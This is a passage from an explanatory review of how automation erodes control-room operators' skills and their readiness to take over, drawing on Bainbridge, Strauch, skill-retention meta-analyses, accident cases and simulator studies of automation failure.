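# Operator skill decay and takeover readiness in highly automated control rooms

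## How automation changes a control-room operator's job

Power grids, nuclear plants, oil refineries and airliners run mostly on automation. For most of a shift, their operators do supervisory control, which means they set goals for the automation, watch it, and act directly only when they have to. They are there largely in case the automation fails or meets something its designers did not foresee. In such a takeover, the operator has to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it.

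Automation also takes away much of the operator's practice for that moment. An operator who ran a process by hand regularly dealt with routine faults, the common and well-understood disturbances that automation can now correct. Since the early 1980s, researchers have warned that losing this practice causes skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of use over weeks to years. If they are right, it lowers takeover readiness, the likelihood that an operator completes a takeover correctly in the time available. The drop probably varies by job, because automation has removed different parts of each.

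### Four shifts

A transmission system operator is the organisation that runs a high-voltage grid and keeps generation and consumption in balance. Any mismatch between the two pushes the grid's frequency away from its nominal value, 50 hertz in most of Europe and 60 in North America. According to *Automatic generation control*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, a central control system now corrects mismatches by sending raise or lower signals to generators every 2 to 4 seconds. IEEE also describes voltage regulators on the generators that absorb random variations within a few seconds. As a result, control-room operators no longer correct small imbalances themselves.

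The people in the room handle what is bigger or slower. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis on Nordic control rooms, describes a balancing engineer who watches and adjusts the frequency, a switching engineer who reroutes power for maintenance or after a disturbance, and an analyst who recalculates how much power the grid can safely transfer. At the time, operators still activated one class of reserve power mainly by telephone, and the Nordic grid companies were automating those calls too. Software has also begun to suggest remedies for overloaded lines. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) uses a set-up in which a dispatcher checks the network at five-minute resolution and accepts the recommended action, asks for an explanation or looks for a different action. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025)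 described such tools in grid control rooms as still at an early stage.

Operators on a nuclear shift do more by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a typical shift in its 2013 training text for inspectors, the *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*. After the handover, the shift manager briefs the crew. Two licensed operators then work the panels of each reactor under a supervisor. One watches the panels and makes routine adjustments to power, water level and pressure. The other runs tests and follows up alarms, so that nothing distracts the first. The room has hundreds of alarm tiles, and the crew expects the alarms that testing and maintenance set off. When an unexpected one lights up, the operator silences it, reports it, checks that no other alarm has come in at the same time, and works through the written procedure for that alarm even if the condition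 has already cleared. Operators need the supervisor's approval to change reactor power, except in an emergency. Only automatic protection can catch the fastest failures, which develop within seconds.

At a refinery console, one person oversees many control loops, each holding a temperature, pressure, flow or level at its target by moving a valve. Many sites add advanced process control, software that continuously adjusts many of these loops at once and does much of what the operator used to do by hand. When the feed changes slightly or the weather cools, the software shifts the valves and the operator sees a flat trend line. The work left to the operator varies by plant. In *Ironies of Automation*, the starting point for most of this field, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the example of a process plant where normal running and shut-down are automatic but people still handle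 start-up and abnormal conditions.

In an airliner, the pilots enter a route, altitudes and speeds. The flight management system steers from one waypoint to the next, the autopilot holds the flight path, and the autothrottle changes engine thrust to hold the speed. The pilots talk to air traffic control, reprogram the route when a clearance changes, set up the aircraft for the approach and monitor. They no longer correct for gusts and small speed errors by hand. Some airlines have had pilots use automation more than the equipment requires. Strauch, a former US accident investigator, reassessed Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* in a 2017 paper of the same name. He describes an airline that told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

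### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's findings and her knowledge of process plants, and her paper reports no experiment of her own. She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to replace them with automation. Designers cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

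Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators make very few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings around the target. She argues that operators who don't use their skills lose the refinements, meaning the sense of how large a correction to make and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. Such an operator has to wait for the effect of each adjustment and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a misjudged correction. The extra corrections also add to the workload. Because something is already wrong with the process at takeover, the operator needs above-average skill and a below-average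 workload.

Diagnosis requires knowledge, which people retrieve less well the less they use it. Bainbridge compares this to a school subject that one passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She adds that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and through seeing whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practical exercises cannot replace it. Perhaps her most worrying point is that the first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, so the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. She reported "some concern" about this in the industry but gave no data, and in 1983 it was too early for much to exist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same worry about newer technology, warning that people who hand tasks to AI agents may never develop the basic skills they would need to step in.

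Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs what researchers now call situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the system, what it means and what will happen next. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly after hours of automatic running hasn't had that preparation and must decide with minimal information.

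Bainbridge argued that operators cannot simply keep watching, citing vigilance experiments from around 1950. These found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source where very little happens. The process therefore needs alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also expected operators to monitor automation poorly once it had worked acceptably for a long period. Later researchers named this tendency automation complacency, meaning insufficient checking of automation that has usually been right. Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer controls the process because it weighs more variables, faster, than a person can. The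 operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings steady until the controller reaches its limit. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 in the 1980s that lost power in one of its four engines while cruising at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger control inputs until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disconnected. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the crew recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the sea.

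Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much operators value their skill, partly because it lets them know that they could take over. The anecdote suggests that some operators wanted the practice they did not get when the process ran automatically.

The studies Bainbridge cites have mixed results. In one pair of experiments, control was better by hand when there was a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather and similar conditions, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think. Bainbridge also accepted that frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice.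 She argued that the most successful automation may require the greatest spending on training, because operators rarely need to intervene. One of her remedies was a short period of hands-on control in every shift.

### Four ways a takeover can fail

Bainbridge's steps combine several failures that need different remedies. The simplest is that the operator cannot do the task well, because the skill has been lost or was never learned. The obvious remedy is practice.

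An operator with good skills may also respond slowly or make mistakes because they haven't been following the process. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. More practice at controlling the plant would do little to fix it, but better displays or an active role in the process beforehand might help a good deal. The problem can look like lost skill, which is one reason to be careful with any study that records only that a takeover went badly.

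A skilled and attentive operator can still misunderstand the automation. An automation surprise is an event in which automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Researchers have staged such events in tests on airline pilots. Strauch's clearest example is a Boeing 777 that struck the edge of the runway at San Francisco in 2013. One of the pilots had reduced thrust by hand, which switched the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled the airspeed. Neither the pilots nor their managers and instructors knew that this could happen.

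The last possibility is that the operator does everything right and runs out of time.

Real cases seldom fit into one category. The captain and staff captain of the cruise ship *Crown Princess* entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automated navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the system's steering limit, which made the turns worse, and later they left the bridge. The second mate, alarmed by the turns, switched to manual steering and set off a series of growing swings. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Strauch reads this as almost exactly the oscillation that Bainbridge had predicted. But the mate also did not know about the settings, and the two captains did not understand them. Even if more practice at the helm had helped him damp the swings, he would not have known why the ship was turning.

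The degree of automation is how much of a task automation does. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, a review by Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), uses a common scheme of four kinds of work that a machine can take on: presenting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). A full-scope simulator is a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant. Companies use it to train and test licensed operators.

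### Time margin

The time margin is the time available before harm minus the time the operator needs to notice, diagnose and act:

time margin = time available − (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act)

The nuclear industry has worked out these quantities in the most detail. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) is a guide to actions that crews take outside the control room after a fire. It counts the available time from the first cue for an action to the moment when harm follows if nobody acts. Diagnosis time includes deciding to act. The time to act includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action has worked, which are all easy to leave out of an estimate made at a desk.

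Even a good operator can respond late, as a hypothetical example shows. A pump that supplies cooling water to a chemical reactor begins to weaken at minute 0. The temperature controller gradually opens the cooling valve, which keeps the temperature flat. At minute 18 the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to rise. An alarm sounds at minute 20. The reactor will overheat and be damaged at minute 32, which leaves the operator 12 minutes to respond.

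The operator is well trained and makes no mistakes. The operator needs 1 minute to notice and locate the alarm, 7 to rule out a faulty sensor and trace the trouble to the pump, and 6 to send a colleague to start the spare pump and see the cooling return. This takes 14 minutes in total, but only 12 are available, so the time margin is −2 minutes. If extra practice cut the diagnosis from 7 minutes to 6, the margin would still be −1 minute. If the operator's speed stayed the same but an added alarm for unusual valve movement went off at minute 12, the operator would have 20 minutes and the margin would be +6. Bainbridge made a similar recommendation, that the automatic system should also monitor the variables for unusual movement.

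The NRC guide asks for more than a small positive time margin because an action can be feasible without being reliable. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews complete it dependably under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible. The extra time covers problems such as locked doors, stiff handwheels and failed radios, as well as differences in people's strength, memory and reaction to stress.

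How quickly a failure develops therefore largely determines what designers can reasonably leave to people. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted automatic protection whatever it cost, and thought the plant should not be built if such protection was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. When failures develop somewhat more slowly, operators can gain time with heavily practised responses. If several minutes are available, an operator can think before shutting the process down by hand, though an aircraft in flight cannot be shut down. US nuclear engineers have turned this reasoning into a standard with time criteria. According to GlobalSpec's summary, these criteria help determine whether an operator may perform a safety action or whether it must be automated.

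Automation can lengthen or shorten the margin between the time operators have to take over and the time they need. Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024), in *Navigating the Future Control Room*, interviewed 16 specialists in nuclear and grid control. Eleven thought that more automation could turn the operator into an observer, and some expected observers to need longer to grasp a situation. Supporters of automation said that advanced safety systems give operators more time to assess a situation before they act. Both could be true of the same plant. If a design gives operators ten more minutes but adds three minutes to the diagnosis, it still makes the takeover easier. These views are expectations from interviews, and the study included no timing measurements.

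### What Strauch found still unsolved

Strauch reviewed the problems Bainbridge had described 34 years earlier and judged that they remained unresolved. He argued that as long as nobody can guarantee a system free of anomalies, regulators and the public will want a person there to deal with them, and that person will have the difficulties she described.

Monitoring shows the change most clearly. Strauch compares three landing accidents. In 1984 a DC-10 touched down in New York about 30 knots faster than the speed its crew had selected. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed to 107 knots when the crew had selected 144. The 777 at San Francisco was about 20 knots too slow. Each crew had left the speed to the autothrottle and did not catch the error in time. The autothrottle had malfunctioned in the first two accidents and had worked as designed in the third. Airlines and regulators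 read accident reports closely and usually train crews to avoid an error after it first appears, so three such accidents over three decades suggest a problem that ordinary training does not fix.

Alarms, Bainbridge's main substitute for human vigilance, had also caused problems. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms reached the control centre almost at once, but the operators took them for a harmless break in the flow. They kept to that diagnosis for over 17 hours, and the supervisors they called in agreed with them. During that time they ran the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. They had plenty of time to diagnose the fault and still got it wrong. They had trained on simulators, but the sessions had become routine, which supports Bainbridge's warning that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault.

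Strauch added a problem that Bainbridge had not foreseen. Designers keep adding functions, but companies do not extend training to match because it costs money. He quotes a 2013 finding by the US aviation regulator that in many cases pilots "train themselves" to use the automation during ordinary flights. Automation can also hide weak skills that an operator had from the start. The captain in a fatal 1994 crash at Columbus, Ohio, had twice failed qualifying flight examinations before passing, and he routinely let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches.

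All of these cases are accidents, several of which Strauch had helped to investigate, so they cannot show how often operators take over successfully. He acknowledged that the broader record had improved. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States, but when he wrote, the latest fatal ones dated from 2009 and 2013. He credited better equipment, including systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft, and better procedures, oversight and training. More successful takeovers may have contributed to the improvement, but so may a reduced need for them, and accident counts do not separate the two.

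He found little progress on practice itself. The airline industry had no industry-wide rule for how much of the work operators should do by hand, and he knew of none in any other industry. Researchers had not yet identified procedures that would give operators the benefits of automation while preserving their manual and diagnostic skills.

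## Experiments on how quickly unused skills fade

Retention experiments measure how much skill a person loses in a given time without practice, which Strauch's accident cases cannot show. Psychologists have run these experiments since the early 1900s. Participants practise a task until they reach a set standard, called the criterion, and then stop for a period called the retention interval. When they do the task again, the experimenter compares the new score with the score at the end of training.

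Tasks are scored on different scales, so researchers usually express skill loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a group's scores spread around the average. For example, students learning to start up a simulated distillation column might finish training with an average score of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. If their average is 70 four weeks later, they have lost one standard deviation, and the average student now performs at a level that about 84% of the group exceeded at the end of training.

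The measured skill loss depends a good deal on how experimenters set up each step of the study. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* that researchers have not settled when training should stop. Some wait for a run of correct trials and others set a fixed number of training hours, so people start the retention interval with different levels of skill.

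People also relearn during the retest. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt by more than two feet and lands the rest within six inches. The golfer's average would look fine, but an operator in a takeover may get only one attempt. Tatel pooled 1,352 before-and-after comparisons from 457 sources. In 378 of them, people did better after the gap. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, so people may still have been learning. For the 122 cases with longer gaps, Tatel suspects relearning during the test, unreported practice, and people working more slowly to avoid mistakes. If so, the published averages understate the loss.

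The earliest experimenters mostly tested themselves. Swift practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Hill went back to the typewriter after 25 years and again after 50. They usually did worse at first than when they had stopped, but they relearned the skill faster than they had originally learned it. Fast relearning helps an operator who returns from long leave and can spend a week beside a colleague, but it is much less useful to one who has 12 minutes before the reactor overheats.

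### The shape of the curve

A forgetting curve plots how much of a skill remains against the time without practice. If people lose the same amount every month, the curve is a straight line. If they lose a fixed share of what is left, it falls steeply at first and then flattens. It could also drop quickly to a minimum and stay there. The table shows the percentage of the gains from training that would remain for each curve. The straight-line column is Tatel's estimate for accuracy, and the other two columns are invented for comparison.

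| Months without practice | Straight line (Tatel) | Half of the remainder lost every 6 months | Quick drop to a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 68 | 71 | 50 |
| 6 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 15 | 5 | 18 | 50 |
| 24 | 0 | 6 | 50 |

In Tatel's data, training improved accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. His line puts the later loss at 0.25 plus about 0.08 for each month without regular use:

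loss after 6 months ≈ 0.25 + (0.08 × 6) = 0.73

That is about half of what people had gained. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal meta-analysis that covers the same number of reports and gives the same monthly rates, estimates that people lose half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months.

The first two columns stay within five points of each other for a year, so only long experiments can distinguish them, and there are few of those. Tatel's main data set contained 493 retention intervals, of which about 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. He also tried curved lines, which fitted the accuracy data better, but he kept the straight line because the curves implied that people regain skill at some point without practising. His line subtracts 0.25 at the very start, which may reflect quick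 early forgetting that a straight line cannot fit.

The shape of the skill decay curve affects how practice should be scheduled, and anyone modeling skill as a stock has to assume a shape. If operators' skill falls to its lowest level within weeks, a refresher every six months leaves them at that level for most of the year. If their skill declines at a steady rate instead, the same refresher comes when they are about halfway to that level.

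### The 1998 meta-analysis and its successors

Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay in 1998, using 189 data points from 53 articles that measured performance before and after a period of non-use. Tatel reprints their results by length of non-use and repeats the analysis for skills that involve physical movement, using only studies from 1998 or earlier. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of data points in brackets.

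| Length of non-use | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel's repeat, accuracy of physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | none (3) | included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
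| Over 1 year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The 1998 result shows a smaller skill loss after one to three months than after a week, although people usually cite it as a steady increase from almost no loss within a day to a very large one after a year. (Tatel's text gives the final figure as 1.40, not 1.27.) The pattern is probably uneven because each row of the table pools different experiments on different tasks, and nobody tracked one group of people across all the intervals. Half of the data points come from intervals of a week or less, and only three come from intervals of more than a year.

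Where both analyses have plenty of data points, they differ most in the first week. Tatel suggests that the 1998 figure is high because Arthur and colleagues included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. Control-room work is nothing like those tasks. But Tatel's definition excludes skills that involve no physical movement, so his figures do not cover an operator's ability to work out from a few trend lines that a pump is failing.

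Arthur and colleagues found that mental skills faded more than physical ones. The average loss was 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as problem-solving and decision-making, and 0.75 on physical tasks, which rely on strength or coordination. If this carries over to the control room, operators should lose their ability to diagnose a fault sooner than their physical skill at adjusting a valve. The cognitive tasks included some with nonsense syllables, though, so the gap for meaningful work may be smaller.

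Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only work-related training. The average loss across 111 results was 0.38, compared with the 0.95 that Arthur and colleagues found overall in 1998. Beyond the first day, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of non-use. Tatel also found that people lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. The 1998 averages therefore probably exaggerate how much people forget about real work in the first weeks. Wang had no data beyond 180 days, and operators can easily go longer than that without seeing a particular fault.

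Arthur and colleagues also found a loss of 1.02 for accuracy and only 0.33 for speed. They had predicted a gap because learners often reach their best accuracy early in training and believe they have mastered the task. In Tatel's larger data set, the monthly rates of loss for speed and accuracy do not differ reliably. Speed gains last longer there mainly because training had improved speed more. Tatel also warns against comparing the two, since people can trade one for the other. In studies that measured both, the two losses were almost unrelated.

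A test that only times operators could therefore miss skill decay, because an operator who has kept their speed but lost some accuracy may start the wrong pump and still finish well within the time margin.

### Complex skills in high-risk industries

Klostermann and colleagues looked for evidence closer to the control room. Their scoping review, which maps the research without pooling numerical results, covers 58 documents from 1972 to 2019 on complex, mostly mental skills. The process industries supplied the most documents, followed closely by the military. About three-fifths of the documents were experiments, with an average retention interval of 17 weeks and a maximum of three years. The review lists factors that seem to slow decay but does not estimate how much they slow it.

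Experiments have found that people forget long sequences with a fixed order and strict timing, such as the start-up of a power plant, faster than continuous work such as problem-solving and making judgements. People remember facts longer than procedures. They also remember a task longer if they understand the logic of its steps.

The evidence on types of task is not very consistent. Arthur and colleagues found more loss on continuous tasks than on fixed sequences, and attributed this to most of their continuous tasks being cognitive. Tatel found a reliable advantage for continuous tasks only where the score combined speed with accuracy. He also found that people retained tasks with more distinct steps better, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about long sequences. Real-world tasks in his data were also more complex than laboratory ones, so he could not tell whether the setting or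 the complexity made the difference. Using these categories alone to decide which control-room skills need practice would be risky.

People with higher cognitive ability still perform better after a period without practice, but mostly because they learned more to begin with, and they seem to lose about as much as everyone else. Work experience slows the loss but does not stop it. One study in the review found that operators lost the most on the simple, standardised skill they had the most experience with, although they had practised it in a refresher. Klostermann and colleagues could not explain this result.

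Training methods are easier to change. Those that improved retention include practising beyond the point of mastery, spreading sessions out, teaching the task to someone else, and making errors in training with feedback on the consequences. Drilling the same tasks helped people remember them but did not help them deal with new situations. Learning how the parts of a system affect one another helped with both. Beginners may need to drill first, because explanations of the whole system can overwhelm people who have not mastered the basic steps.

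Skills could last even when the simulator looked little like the real equipment. It mattered more that trainees could connect what they were doing to the actual job. Software that directs an operator's eyes to the relevant part of the screen raised production and reduced errors after a gap in practice, but it did not prevent the skill from fading. In Kluge and Frank's experiments, even small refreshers slowed the loss.

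Nearly all of this research tests people one at a time, while nuclear and grid operators work in crews. The few team studies in the review found that, besides what each member forgets, teams get worse at coordinating and at maintaining a shared understanding of the situation. In one experiment, the teams that did best after a break had trained with deliberate disruptions to their usual ways of communicating. A crew whose members all pass individual tests could still have lost some of its ability to work together, which those tests do not measure.

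### Three weeks on a debutaniser

In a typical retention experiment, people stop doing the task altogether. A refinery operator whose plant uses advanced process control still watches the process all shift, which might be enough to maintain the skill. Many people in the industry suspected that it was not, and some companies were already switching the software off for a week at a time so that operators could practise, without any data on whether this was necessary.

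The Center for Operator Performance, which the automation supplier Emerson describes as a consortium of process companies and vendors, commissioned a study from James Henry at Lamar University in Texas. The centre's founder, Dave Strobhar, described the study in a *Chemical Processing* interview, *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). Henry spent about three weeks teaching engineering students to run a debutaniser, a distillation column that separates butane and lighter gases from heavier liquids, and brought them to a level they could sustain. The students then worked for different lengths of time with advanced process control switched on or off.

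After one week with the software running the column, the students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks without having to intervene, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to about 30%. It fell no further among students who spent three to six weeks with the software.

Strobhar did not give the number of students, the spread of their scores or Henry's definition of accuracy, so the plateau is hard to interpret. If an untrained student would score close to zero, Henry's students kept half of what they had learned. If an untrained student would score 30%, they had lost everything they had learned within two weeks, which would explain why their scores stopped falling.

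Either way, these students lost at least half of their gains in two weeks, while Tatel's line for accuracy predicts a loss of about a fifth. Running a column is largely mental work, which may explain part of the difference. The students had also reached only 60% accuracy, so they had probably not learned the task well.

Some of the drop may come from the out-of-the-loop problem rather than skill decay, because a student who takes over after two weeks of watching may not know the column's current state. To separate the two, Henry would have needed a group that spent the same two weeks away from the column and then got time to study its current state before taking control. Strobhar did not mention such a group. The distinction matters a lot for choosing a remedy, though it may not matter much to a plant manager who only wants to know whether operators can cope when the software trips.

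Strobhar reasoned that if operators kept their skill for four months, a plant could afford to switch off the software now and then. If they lose it within two weeks, the plant would have to do so constantly and would give up much of the money the software earns. He thought an hour of manual control in a shift might work better, but had no data on it.

### From students to veteran operators

Strobhar expected experienced operators to score higher than the students but show much the same pattern, because he had seen this in other comparisons of the two groups. He is probably right that experienced operators would get worse, but there is much less reason to expect this to happen in two weeks.

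Most participants in retention experiments are novices with days or weeks of training. Psychologists often divide learning into three phases. Learners first work from rules they have to keep in mind, then apply the rules with few errors, and finally perform the task with little effort or attention. Tatel notes that few people reach the last phase during training. A student with 60% accuracy certainly hasn't reached it, while someone with twenty years at a console reached it long ago for everyday adjustments.

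The evidence that overlearned skills last longer is limited. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that practice beyond the point of mastery improved retention by a moderate 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, though 87% of the studies they analysed did not report enough information to judge. Extra trials in a laboratory are also a poor substitute for years of work, which tests of working airline pilots reflect much better.

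Even veteran operators have overlearned only some of their skills. An operator may have corrected a drifting temperature thousands of times but dealt with a total loss of cooling only twice, both times in a simulator. The skill of correcting the temperature might survive a long period of automatic running, but the skill of handling a loss of cooling was never strong and could fade much as a student's does. A serious takeover is more likely to require the weaker skill.

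Unlike students, operators may also get some practice during the gap, when the software trips or a colleague needs help. Tatel found that people lost accuracy more slowly when they had occasional chances to perform the task. But operators' gaps can be far longer. An operator may last have started up the plant by hand four years ago. Tatel's data set included only two intervals longer than two years (five and ten years), and he left both out of his estimates because they would have distorted the line.

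The students are a better match for new operators, who may get a short course on a process and then hand it to software that runs it well. Bainbridge worried about operators like these, who never had years of manual work. An operator once told Strobhar that advanced process control "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". Strobhar's own concern was plants that rely on the software to make up for retiring staff. The software performs like an experienced operator every day, so a plant can run well for years before anyone finds out how little its newer operators can do without it.

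## Simulator experiments on taking over when automation fails

Henry's debutaniser study did not establish whether the students had lost their skill or had only lost track of the column. Most simulator experiments on takeovers avoid this ambiguity because they are short. Participants learn a task, leave it to automation for minutes or hours, and take over when the experimenter causes a failure. Few people forget a task that quickly, so if participants who had more automation take over badly, they have probably lost track of the process or stopped checking the automation. Because they are short, these experiments also reveal little about how ten years of automatic running affects an operator.

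Early experimenters, who mostly tested students on simple tasks, found clear harm. Researchers who used nuclear control-room simulators found much less, and the two groups still disagree about why.

### Slow decisions and missed failures

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a decision. They varied how much of the decision the program handled, then made it fail. People who had relied on the program for more of the decision took longer to decide on their own, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. People who had handled part of the decision themselves did better than those who had left all of it to the program. More automation did not reduce the workload that people reported.

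Endsley and Kiris measured the delay that starts once a person knows that the automation has failed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied whether people notice the failure at all. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The software caught a constant share of faults for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with the constant software were missing substantially more of the faults it let through than the others were.

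*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same set-up in more detail, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The software caught 14 of them at steady high reliability and nine at steady low reliability, leaving the rest to the participant. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault. After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of these missed faults. People with steady software still caught a low percentage, with no significant difference between high and low reliability.

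That last result is odd, because people have good reason to check software that misses seven faults in ten minutes. The experimenters' explanation was that people form an early view of how automation behaves and revise it only if the behaviour changes. The experimenters switched the software off for the final 20 minutes. The people whose software had behaved consistently improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others.

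It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a control room. In the 1993 experiments, people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was. The misses therefore seem to come from dividing attention between tasks, which would make a busy shift riskier than a quiet one. Half-hour sessions cannot test Bainbridge's worry about long, uneventful watches, however. Industrial automation also fails far less often than twice in ten minutes. When later experimenters raised the reliability to realistic levels, with only one failure over three sessions, participants monitored badly and got worse as they gained experience with the system.

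A separate experiment in the 1992 report was more reassuring. Another 24 people completed four cycles, each with ten minutes of manual work, ten minutes with one task automated and ten more minutes of manual work. They did no worse when they returned to manual control, so short periods of automation seem harmless, at least for tasks this simple.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. It is still the main evidence for the lumberjack effect.

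The experimenters had measured different things, from steering errors to decision times, so Onnasch and colleagues converted the results to ranks. Suppose that people in one experiment take 10 seconds to respond after a failure when they work by hand, 14 seconds with partial automation and 19 seconds with full automation. If all three times differ significantly, each step up in automation slowed the response, and the study scores −1. If only the 14 and 19 seconds do not differ significantly, they count as a tie and the score is −0.82. If none of the times differ significantly, the score is 0. A positive score means that people did better with more automation, except for workload, where it means a heavier load.

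| Measure | Studies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As the lumberjack effect predicts, more automation went with better routine work and less effort, but also with poorer awareness and poorer takeovers. Onnasch and colleagues also found that harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. On a refinery console, that would be the step from predicting the temperature to selecting how far to open the valve. Wickens (2021) still defended the same basic argument in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk at NASA.

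The result for takeovers is less solid than the one for routine work. Only nine of the 18 studies measured performance after a failure. Five found that more automation made it worse, two found no relationship, and two found that it helped, though one of these effects was close to zero. The average effect is statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for harm (p = 0.03). A two-sided test, which also allows for a benefit, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

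The scoring also leaves out the size of an effect. Delays of one second and one minute both count as −1 if they are statistically reliable, but only the one-minute delay is likely to use up an operator's time margin. Even if the lumberjack effect holds everywhere, a designer can't tell from the meta-analysis how many extra minutes to allow.

### Where were the professionals?

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, have been the most persistent critics. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 studies had tested anyone other than students. Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots, and Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers. The other two studies tested military personnel, but in one the task was unrelated to their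 expertise. Across the four studies, Jamieson and Skraaning saw little evidence that the degree of automation predicted anything.

The gap is even wider for takeovers than previously described. Of the nine studies that measured performance after a failure, only one tested professionals (air traffic controllers), and its score was zero.

However, a small study can easily produce a zero, because any difference that isn't statistically significant counts as a tie. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was unreliable, the controllers tended to do worse with it than by hand. The difference could have been chance (p = 0.14), and the unreliable condition always came last, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The military studies were even smaller, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other.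 Onnasch and colleagues also cited the pilot study as an example of the full trade-off between routine and failure performance, but their average for failures does not include it, presumably because that average covers only complete breakdowns of the automation.

The 18 studies contain almost no information about professionals taking over, so they do not show that professionals are immune. This gap supports Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about how people use the meta-analysis, but they cannot draw a result of their own from it.

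### Four nuclear experiments

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four older simulator experiments, most of them from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway.

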